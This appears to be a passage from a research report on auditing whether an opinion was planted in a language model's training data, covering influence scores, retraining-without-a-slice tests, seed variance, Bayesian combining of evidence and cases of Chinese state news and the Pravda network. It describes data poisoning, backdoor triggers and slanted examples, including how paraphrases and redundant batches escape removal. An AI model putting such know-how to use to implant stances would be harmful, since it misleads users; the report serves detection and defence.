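*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* ranked 5 million documents by their influence on a model's answers to 40 factual questions. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of the questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 30% with a 35-billion-parameter one. The remaining questions can't all be counted as failures of the influence scores, because the documents were a sample of the corpus and may not have contained some of the answers, and because the researchers chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

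The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Chang and colleagues found that influential text was more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. In the other study, the larger model had the lower rate, with 12 questions against the smaller model's 22. This is weak evidence of a trend because the counts are small and only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models.

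### Can a document matter without stating the claim?

Defenders of influence methods can reply that these tests use the wrong criterion, because a document may change an answer without stating it. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model had to name the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The top passage gave the writer's birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could reasonably guess Dutch. For Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different person called Alemayehu, but the first name alone may have suggested Ethiopia.

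The training-step results support this reply. Text that TrackStar selected raised the probability of the right answer more than sentences stating the fact did. So TrackStar was detecting a real effect on the model, even when a human reader would have called the text irrelevant.

But the test is close to what TrackStar already computes. A single training step on a document changes the answer in proportion to how well the document's gradient lines up with the answer's, and TrackStar ranks documents by a version of the same quantity. The test therefore shows which text would push the finished model further, rather than which text originally taught it the answer. More training on a sentence that the model learned from thousands of steps earlier may change it very little, which could also explain why the sentences stating the fact had so little effect. Chang and colleagues suspect that something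 similar happened with very common facts, for which fewer of the top passages stated the fact.

The defence holds when someone has shown, without relying on the scores, that the document affected the answer. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the document. Otherwise the defence can excuse almost any result. For example, TrackStar's top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was a listing for a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues class it as noise, but somebody could probably find a connection between the two.

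Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, that an understandable pattern among the top-ranked documents is only a hypothesis about why they scored highly. Overlapping words or a common source could produce the same scores. If Larch's top documents all praise deposits, they might still rank highly because they are short, chatty blog posts.

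The defence is also less useful for showing that someone planted an opinion than for showing that the model depended on a document. The page about Amsterdam helped the model guess a language, but nobody published it for that purpose. An auditor who accuses someone of planting an opinion needs documents that argue for that opinion.

### Objections to the formula

Some critics doubt that influence functions estimate the right quantity even in principle, because the derivation assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, and language models seldom do. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the usual fixes change what is estimated, so the result is no longer the effect of removing a document and retraining.

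*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why influence functions succeed. It proves that, under certain assumptions, they approximate unrolled differentiation if training lasts long enough. Unlike earlier derivations, the proof doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point. However, it doesn't guarantee good scores for a model whose developer stopped training early.

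Random variation between training runs is a harder problem. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier twice, changing only the order of two training images. One image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. The training order may really have made that image matter more in one run. But an auditor who planned to retrain Larch with a new order could not rely on a score that applied only to the old order.

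Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting how a document changes the distribution of results across many runs. In a small demonstration, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made individual runs vary much more. A method that predicted only the average would miss a slice that left the average stance of many retrained Larches near 60% but made a few of them strongly favour deposits.

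*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also objects that influence functions can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning data. Even within pretraining, Nishida and colleagues found across 18 training runs that literary text did more to move the models towards their final parameters early on, while text on science and technology did more later.

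Finally, Matlin and colleagues warn that summed scores do not equal a group effect, which matters most for a planted slice.

Sindlinger and colleagues' results show that influence scores have some use, but these objections mean that a high score can't replace the retraining experiment it approximates.

### Tracing a direction instead of an answer

An influence function measures how training examples affect a whole piece of text, including the parts unrelated to the auditor's question. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fine-tuned model whose violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence scores pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while their method pointed to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

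Concept Influence replaces the answer with a direction in the model's activations:

1. Choose a direction *v* that represents the trait, for example from a linear probe.
2. Run the model on a test text and take the activation *a* at one layer. The product *v · a* measures how strongly the trait is present.
3. Compute *c*, the gradient of *v · a* with respect to the model's parameters.
4. Use *c* in place of the gradient of the answer's loss.

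With the sign convention used so far, the score for a training document with gradient *g* is:

*concept score = −c · H⁻¹g*

The minus sign is needed because a higher activation means more of the trait, whereas a higher loss means the answer is less likely. Kowal and colleagues write the formula without it.

They also derive two shortcuts that need no curvature and no parameter gradients. *Projection Difference* takes the activation for a training response, subtracts the activation for the response the model would have written itself, and measures the result along *v*. *Vector Filter* skips the subtraction:

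*Vector Filter score = v · (activation for the training document)*

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using directions for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The prompts in one dataset, Misaligned Opinions, are survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The ordinary answers describe several views, while the harmful ones take an extreme position and invent evidence, such as leaked documents about a German plan for European dominance.

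Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the ordinary ones better than standard influence functions did. Kowal and colleagues confirmed this by retraining on filtered data. The shortcuts did well on the opinions and on a set of bad medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on a set of wrong answers to school maths problems, which look nothing like "evil".

| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
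|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The twentyfold speedup therefore applies only to Vector Filter, and Concept Influence saves no time. The figures also exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature. At these speeds, the same hardware would need about 7 years to run Vector Filter on the Olmo 3 mix and more than 140 years to run Concept Influence, assuming documents of similar length.

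Another drawback of Vector Filter is that it measures whether a document resembles the trait, so it would give the same score to a document the model had never trained on. Influence is worth computing because it estimates the effect of training on a document. For Larch, Vector Filter would be another way to search for pro-deposit text.

To use Concept Influence on Larch, an auditor would need a direction for "favours deposits over kerbside collection". The auditor could compute one by averaging the difference in activations between matched texts on the two sides. That direction might also capture differences in style or vocabulary, and the scores would then reflect those too. The results for "evil" may not carry over, because it is a much broader trait than a view about bottles.

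In a further experiment on real conversations from a public dataset, 2% to 3% of them toxic, Vector Filter did best overall. Concept Influence mostly lost the clear advantage over standard influence functions it had in the half-and-half mixtures. It did slightly worse when the researchers kept only a very small share of the data, though within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%.

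### Comparing activations and their gradients

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also work with activations, but they don't choose a trait beforehand. For each training example, they record the activation at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response. The gradient shows how the activation would have to change to make that response more likely. They join the two lists of numbers and rank training examples by how closely the combined list matches the one for the bad answer.

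The tests used fine-tuning sets in which 5% or 10% of the examples were bad. One set of 1,000 examples included 100 with a planted factual error, such as giving Na (sodium) as the symbol for silver. Between 88% and 98% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, depending on the error and the model. For harmful answers and for a backdoor, the figure was at least 98%. With LESS, an influence method that compares gradient directions at several checkpoints, it was 43% to 56% for harmful answers and less than 10% for the backdoor.

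These numbers are impressive, but the task was fairly easy. All the planted errors about silver gave the same wrong answer, and the other 900 examples were general instructions. A search for "Na" might have done nearly as well, but Li, Zhao and colleagues did not compare their results with keyword search. The backdoor examples also all began with the same trigger. A method that only found similar prompts would score well in both tests, even if it did not identify a cause.

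The method also relies on the boundary between prompt and response. A blog post in a pretraining corpus has no such boundary, so an auditor would have to choose two points in the post to use instead. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that Nishida and colleagues describe, found that no attribution method did best on every task, which is another reason not to expect these results to hold for web text.

### From a half-and-half mixture to 300 documents

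A method that picked examples at random from a half-harmful dataset would be right half the time. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, Larch's 300 documents would make up only about one in 13 million. If a method flagged 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others (invented figures), about one in 140,000 flagged documents would be planted.

| Documents searched | Planted | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged documents that are planted |
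|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, half of them planted | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10,000 from a keyword search | 300 | 270 | 97 | 74% |
| 3.87 billion | 300 | 270 | 38.7 million | 0.0007% |

The method is nearly perfect in the first row and useless in the last. The middle row shows why it makes sense to run a keyword search first, but its figures are too optimistic, because the search would return many sincere arguments for deposits and the method would wrongly flag far more than 1% of them.

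*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence only as a first filter, to protect models that summarise text. It selects the 20% of fine-tuning examples with the strongest influence, then checks their meaning by other means. The filter relies on poisoned examples having unusually large effects because they teach an unnatural link, such as a negative summary of a positive document. A planted blog post in favour of deposits teaches no unnatural link, so its influence may not stand out.

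Panda and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on planted opinions. They added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 conversations, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. On ten two-choice questions per topic, negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

f-INE compares the test question's gradient with those of training batches at 100 points during training, with and without a given example. The example scores highly if the two sets of results are easy to tell apart. This can reveal an example that has a strong effect only occasionally, which an average would hide. One such example was a gently slanted short story about Biden's childhood. It scored 2.64 with f-INE, which placed it in the top 10%, and only 0.04 with LESS.

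The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained just over 60% of the slanted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. By a rough calculation, that is 30 slanted examples out of 210, so about six in seven flagged examples were not slanted. About one in twenty training examples was a planted example about Biden, and the dataset was small enough for a person to read in full.

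For pretraining, the closest evidence concerns toxic language that nobody had planted. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence functions to find text that made a model toxic. According to Matlin and colleagues, scoring whole documents worked poorly, and removing the highest-scoring tenth reduced toxicity by 10% at most. The scores did not separate toxic passages from shared function words or from odd tokens in harmless text. Scoring individual tokens and subtracting influence on non-toxic text worked much better. For Larch, this favours scoring passages instead of whole pages, especially if the suspicious text is in comments.

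No published study appears to have tested whether influence scores can find an opinion planted in pretraining data. A researcher could test this by training a small model on text that includes planted passages favouring one company, scoring those passages along with a sample of the other training text, and counting how many of the planted passages reached the top of the ranking. The test would be most informative if it also included sincere text favouring the same company, since an auditor would find those documents hardest to tell apart from the planted ones.

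## Removing the suspected text and retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if a document had been left out of its training data. In a removal test, an auditor trains that model and measures its behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models to evaluate influence scores, but comparing the models in a pair also gives an auditor the most direct evidence available that a behavior depends on the document.

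### Running the test

1. Write down the stance test before retraining anything: the questions, their wordings, the grader and how large a change would count.
2. Settle on the slice, and on several control slices of the same size and topic.
3. Retrain on all the data with new seeds. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the documents.
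4. Retrain without the slice, and separately without each control slice, using the same seeds.
5. Give every model the stance test, plus some questions on neighbouring topics.

Retraining on all the data is worthwhile even though Larch already exists, because Larch is the product of only one seed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, picked 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model answered correctly. When they retrained the model on the same data with eight other seeds, the new models got 86% of those facts right on average. If they had compared their removal runs with the original model, they would have attributed a 14-point drop to the removal when it was ordinary variation. An auditor who picks a dispute because Larch's score on it is unusually high would make the same error by comparing removal runs with Larch.

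The choice of control also matters. If the slice contains only pro-deposit posts, removing it tilts the corpus towards kerbside collection, while removing 300 random documents about deposits barely does. A stricter control removes 300 sincere documents that also favour deposits. If Larch's score falls just as far without those, the stance depends on a small amount of pro-deposit text, and the suspicious documents have no special effect.

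Deleting text also shortens training slightly, as *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on a faster influence method, points out. Control slices of equal size cancel this effect. *LoRIF* trained a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times to measure the effect of deleting each of 50 training sequences under 50 seeds. It paired runs by seed, so that they shared their starting parameters and document order, and it left a gap in the batch for each deleted sequence so that later sequences stayed in place. The measured effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the influence scores, which is a good reason to run the test rather than rely on the scores.

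### An invented case

Larch favours fortnightly bin collection on 64% of its test items, and comparable models score 54%. Suppose an auditor suspects a slice of 250 documents and gets these results:

| Training data | Stance scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64% | 64% |
| Without the slice | 52%, 53%, 54% | 53% |
| Without a control slice | 63%, 64%, 65% | 64% |

The slice accounts for about 11 points. Scores within each group of three have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the standard error of the difference is:

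*√(1²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 0.82 percentage points*

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from 8.7 to 13.3 points. An auditor can avoid assuming a bell curve by looking only at the order of the scores. The three lowest all came from the runs without the slice, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the slice made no difference.

This interval accounts only for variation between seeds on these particular questions. If it also included variation between questions, at the level seen in the earlier comparison with another model, it would widen to roughly 5 to 17 points.

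When retrained without the slice, Larch scores about the same as comparable models, so the slice explains the whole difference between them. The test can't show whether anyone wrote the documents to influence a model. It also removes all the documents in the slice together, so just 20 of them could be causing the whole difference.

### How much scores vary between seeds

Three runs per group were enough here because the gap was large and the scores barely varied. Real models are less predictable. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most behaved consistently across seeds, but some runs were outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the documents came in the same order.

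A model's predictions for the words that matter in a stance test may be among the least stable across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agreed less in their predictions for rare words and content words than for common words and function words such as "the". In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), bias scores also varied moderately between three fine-tuning seeds, and somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test. Averaging over the seeds recovered the overall pattern.

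Random variation between training runs obscures small effects the most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes a change to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, repeated with three seeds. The large gains appeared with all three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap:

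*runs per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between seeds / gap)²*

If scores vary by 3 points between seeds and the gap is also 3 points, the auditor needs 16 runs without the slice and 16 control runs. For a model like the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, those 32 runs would cost about $88 million.

Some of that noise can be estimated and subtracted. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random subsets of their data and compared the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the subset. The ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, where the seed mattered more than the data, but only 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. Their correction works with as few as two seeds per subset, because it pools the seed variance over all the subsets:

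*variance between subsets = variance of the subset averages − (seed variance / seeds per subset)*

An auditor could apply this to control slices. Suppose the auditor retrains with two seeds for each of ten control slices, the slice averages have a variance of 2.25, and the seed variance is 2. The variance due to the choice of slice is then 2.25 − 2/2 = 1.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An 11-point effect would be far outside that spread.

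The auditor probably doesn't need to reproduce the developer's exact document order. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added text to the training data of an OLMo 2 model and measured how much better the model predicted that text than matched text it had not seen. The average effect was the same whether the clean model used for comparison was trained in the same order or a different one. But the researchers had the exact data mixture, which an outside auditor might not have.

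### What happens when researchers delete influential text

Removing enough text can change a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out most discussion of AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the misaligned action in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the researchers to repeat any with another seed. The 14-point gap is probably too large to be seed noise, but the experiment removed most discussion of a topic, so it is weak evidence about the effect of removing only a few hundred documents on one.

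Results for smaller removals are less encouraging. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven of its habits, including a liberal lean, China-friendly answers and a tendency to present both sides. They ranked the examples by several methods, such as linear probes, EK-FAC and a language model that read each one, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

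When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, the language model's ranking caught 97% of the risky examples, and removing them eliminated the misconduct that the mixture had caused. EK-FAC's ranking did much worse. Removing the half of the examples it ranked highest cut the misconduct rate from 18.7% to 12.2%, while removing a random half cut it to 13.9%.

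Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits were already present before fine-tuning, and that training on almost any assistant-style text brought them out. If so, no particular part of the fine-tuning data was responsible. They used a small sample of the data and trained only added LoRA weights, so full post-training might teach more. Still, removing text from one stage of training can't remove a stance that the model learned in another.

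### Deletion, upweighting and rewriting

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether the problem lies in the choice of examples or in deletion itself. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples with the most influence on *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They took the 2.5% of examples that the scores marked as most helpful to abstention, and the 2.5% marked as most harmful. They then retrained each model after one of these changes:

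- deleting the examples
- upweighting them, so that each counted double
- rewriting the responses to abstain, or to answer regardless, while leaving the questions alone

They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to random sets of equal size.

Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples changed abstention strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

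They repeated the experiment on safety refusals with the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests (higher is better). The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change | Examples ranked most helpful | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Upweighted | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
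| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples did slightly more damage than deleting the supposedly helpful ones, though the difference may be noise. Rewriting examples to comply had a clear effect, but rewriting random examples produced about half of that effect, so much of it came from the new text and not from which examples were rewritten.

An audit therefore can't substitute rewriting for deletion. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 documents for deposits and 1,000 against. Deleting 300 of the favourable ones leaves 41% in favour. Rewriting those 300 to oppose deposits leaves 35% in favour, because it also adds 300 opposing documents. Larch might change its answers after the rewrite even if the original 300 had never affected it. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that deleting, reweighting and replacing data answer different questions, so evidence about one isn't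 enough to answer another.

The study also gives a reason not to rule out a slice of the data too quickly as the source of an opinion. If deleting influential examples changes little, the examples may have had no effect, or the model may have learned the same thing from the rest of the data.

### Slices that hide each other

The redundancy problem described earlier also affects removal tests. If either of two planted batches is enough to produce Larch's preference for bottle deposits, its score falls from 78% to 56% only when the auditor removes both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten batches would need 1,024 training runs. Instead, the auditor can remove everything suspicious at once and, if the score falls, restore one batch at a time to see which of them brings the stance back. The control slices must be as large as the removed text, so removing 600 documents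 requires control slices of 600.

Rosser and Lee found overlap like this in real training data. Fine-tuning only on coding problems produced a liberal lean and answers that presented both sides, and so did fine-tuning only on reasoning and science problems. Removing just one of these categories would not have removed either tendency.

The auditor may not find the second batch with influence scores. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts and checked how many of the responsible documents each influence method ranked at the top. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share recovered fell from about 90% to less than 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. Changing how the methods scored individual tokens solved most of this problem on the simpler of the study's two tasks but helped much less on the harder one.

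### Text the auditor missed

Paraphrases cause the same problem as a second batch. In the invented curve used earlier, *n* planted documents raise the stance score by 22 × (1 − e^(−n/100)) points. If a campaign planted 600 documents and the auditor finds 300, removing them lowers the score by only about 1 point. Even if the campaign planted 300 and the auditor finds 270, the remaining 30 still add almost 6 points.

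Retraining can work poorly when the defender has found only some of the poisoned data. *Potion* (2024) tested this on image classifiers with up to 2% of the training images poisoned. Across a range of discovery rates, retraining without the known poisoned images removed 41% of the poison's effect on average. The images contained a backdoor trigger, which a few examples can be enough to teach, so retraining may remove more of the effect of an implanted opinion.

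Language models can also reconstruct text from near-copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model on altered versions of certain passages, and it completed 74% of the originals word for word without having been trained on them. Removing only exact copies of a planted post may therefore have very little effect. An auditor can widen the removed slice in stages, from exact copies to near-copies to texts with similar embeddings, and check whether the score keeps falling. Each stage will also remove more sincere text, so each needs its own controls.

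Sometimes the responsible text doesn't state the claim. Yu and colleagues removed all 11,522 training examples that stated any of their 50 facts, and accuracy fell by only 9 points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by their best influence method lowered it by 46 points. Part of that drop was general, since accuracy on other facts of the same kind fell by 14 points. The stance test should therefore include neighbouring topics. If Larch also no longer favours recycling batteries after retraining without the slice, the slice affected more than its view about bottles.

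### A slice that looks stronger than it is

Unlike the errors described so far, which make a slice look harmless, choosing and testing a slice on the same prompts makes it look harmful. The same problem occurs with summed influence scores. The removal test therefore needs questions that weren't used to choose the slice.

Testing many slices also inflates the largest measured effect. Suppose an auditor tests 20 slices that have no effect, and the measured effects vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest measured effect will be about 3.7 points on average. The auditor should retest the slice with the largest effect using new questions and new seeds, and report how many slices were tested in total.

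Matlin and colleagues recommend testing on a different format as well as different questions. If the auditor used matched sentences to choose the slice, the removal test could score Larch's written answers instead.

### Cheaper substitutes

Even the six retraining runs in the bin example would cost about $16.5 million at the scale of the largest Olmo 3 model. The alternatives are cheaper because each relies on an assumption that full retraining would test.

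| Substitute | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Retrain a smaller model | The slice affects small and large models alike |
| Retrain from a late checkpoint | The model met most of the slice after that checkpoint |
| Add the slice to a clean model | Text that can produce the stance did produce it |
| Unlearn the slice | The adjusted model resembles one that never saw the slice |

Smaller models can stand in fairly well for larger ones when the change in data is large. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models on ten datasets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model, and the smaller model took 175 times less computing power to train. An even smaller model failed on two of the six tests. But the researchers swapped whole datasets, and removing 300 documents is a far subtler change.

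A small model also trains on less text, so the auditor must decide how much of the slice to keep. If the corpus is one-hundredth the size, keeping all 300 documents makes their share a hundred times larger, while keeping their share the same leaves only three documents. Nobody knows whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters more for opinions, so it makes sense to run both versions.

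**Restarting from a late checkpoint** helps if the developer added the suspect text late in training. If the 300 documents were spread evenly through pretraining, restarting from 90% of the way through would remove only about 30 of them. The effect of text also depends on when the model sees it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI at the end changed the base model more than adding about ten times as much throughout. After post-training, the model that had seen such text throughout did slightly better.

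Training a clean model on the suspected text shows whether the text can produce the stance, but not whether Larch would have developed the stance without it. Researchers did this with Chinese state-scripted news by continuing the pretraining of an existing model. Text seen late in training can have an outsized effect, so a positive result may exaggerate the effect the same documents had when scattered through a full corpus.

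Running several tests in one training run reduces the compute needed further. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten unrelated experiments while training one 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its training tokens, and found negligible interference between the experiments. An auditor could similarly remove slices on ten unrelated disputes at once. Each dispute would still need control slices on the same topic, and two disputes as closely related as bottle deposits and battery take-back should not share a run.

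***Unlearning*** adjusts a finished model to make it behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Results vary a lot. *MUBox* (2025) tests unlearning on image classifiers and found that some methods left the effect of poisoned images almost intact, while another reduced the model's general accuracy when it had to unlearn more images. Matlin and colleagues warn that unlearning can damage related knowledge, and that the behaviour it suppresses can return after the model trains on unrelated facts.

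Unlearning can also mislead an auditor about the source of an opinion, because pushing Larch away from 300 pro-deposit posts may weaken its preference for deposits whether or not those posts caused it. The auditor should therefore also unlearn 300 similar posts that Larch never trained on. If Larch's score falls just as far, the first drop is not evidence that the suspected slice caused the preference.

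### Combining the evidence

An auditor usually ends up with several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Bayes' rule combines them through *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if someone implanted the opinion, divided by its probability if nobody did:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …*

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that before any testing the odds that someone implanted Larch's preference for fortnightly bins are 1:99, or 1%. The unusual stance score has a ratio of 5, concentrated influence has a ratio of 2, and copied wording on unrelated sites has a ratio of 4:

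*1:99 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 40:99, or 40/139 ≈ 29%*

The removal test then gives a ratio of 30:

*40:99 × 30 = 1,200:99, or 1,200/1,299 ≈ 92%*

A ratio of 30 would be right if the slice passed the removal test in 90% of cases where someone had implanted the opinion and in 3% of cases where nobody had. On an obscure topic, honest documents would pass much more often, because there are few of them. If they passed 15% of the time, the ratio would fall to 6 and the final probability to 71%.

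Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when someone implanted the opinion and when no one did. That is often false. If the influence is concentrated because 80 sites copied one press release, an auditor who already knows about the copying learns nothing from the concentration, so its ratio should be 1 instead of 2. The removal test also overlaps with the influence scores, which predict its result. The table shows the result of correcting for both overlaps, supposing that the second one cuts the removal test's ratio from 30 to 10.

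| Treatment of the evidence | Before the removal test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 29% | 92% |
| Influence adds nothing to copied wording | 17% | 86% |
| The same, and the removal test's ratio is 10 | 17% | 67% |

The starting odds affect the result as much as any of the tests. The figure of 1:99 is a guess, because nobody has counted how often people succeed in implanting opinions in language models. With starting odds of 1:999, the same four ratios give a probability of 55%, even if every piece of evidence is independent.

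## Two real cases: Chinese state media and the Pravda network

Those starting odds would be less of a guess if there were confirmed cases to count. Two well-documented candidates are news that the Chinese state writes or selects, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that may be aimed more at web crawlers than at readers. Researchers have traced the Chinese text from newspapers into training data and found signs of it in the answers of commercial models. They have also found Pravda text in a public web archive, but have not shown that it changed any model's opinions.

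### Scripted news in a training corpus

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They started from two collections of Chinese news. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

In the first study, researchers compared both collections with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the overlap in their five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, while documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

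A threshold as low as 0.2 can still indicate copying, because a crawled page often contains menus, adverts and several unrelated stories. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either of one text from the other or of both from a common source, and the other assistant judged that 95% did. Most matching pages shared passages with the state articles rather than reprinting them whole.

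Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official Chinese domains would therefore miss most of this text, and so would an auditor who looked for a common owner.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but they identified the state text by matching passages and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's text by matching passages too, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is the fairer figure.

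The first study shows that state-written news spreads beyond official sites and reaches training data. However, it covers only one open corpus, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their training data.

### Reciting text as evidence of training

An auditor who can't see the training data can check whether a model recites the suspected text. In the second study, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state articles from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that were typical of the rest. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending:

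*normalised edit distance = characters added, deleted or replaced / length of the longer text*

A distance below 0.4 counted as memorised. For example, two 15-character endings that differed in three characters would have a distance of 0.2.

The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for the general phrases. Rates this low are normal. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one model with 6 billion parameters could reproduce only about 1% of its training data. Models recite text more often if it was repeated in training, so if a model fails to recite a text, that is only weak evidence that the text was absent.

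A model can also recite a phrase it hasn't memorized if the text is easy to guess. The researchers estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state phrases less predictable than the general ones, many of which seem to be standard website disclaimers. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result.

However, several of the memorised state phrases are party slogans, such as a string of references to the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". Official documents constantly repeat these slogans and critics quote them, so a model that completes one has probably trained on the slogan, but not necessarily on any of the articles in the collection. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles, and the models could reproduce some of those as well.

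Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, has since rerun the test on models from 2026 and found much higher memorisation rates, though changes in the test may explain some of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion site, the new models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with general phrases in the same model avoids this problem, and the rate for state phrases is still at least as high as the rate for general phrases.

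Memorisation is evidence only that the text was in the training data. A model can recite a party slogan and still describe the party critically, so the next question is whether training on this text changes a model's answers.

### Adding the text to a model

For the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

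- one trained on scripted news
- one trained on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- one trained on random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding text from the other two sets

They then gave every version the same English post-training and asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining. A result of 50% would mean no change.

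After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents raised this figure by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

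The scripted articles produced a larger shift than either the unscripted articles or the random web pages, so neither the additional Chinese text nor the events in the news can fully explain it. Something about the scripted text itself made a difference, perhaps its content or its consistent phrasing.

Like any test that adds a slice of text to a clean model's training, the experiment doesn't show what the text did to ChatGPT or Claude. The state news also came last in training, and Waight and colleagues trained only LoRA weights added to the model. The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so many of those answers could have barely changed.

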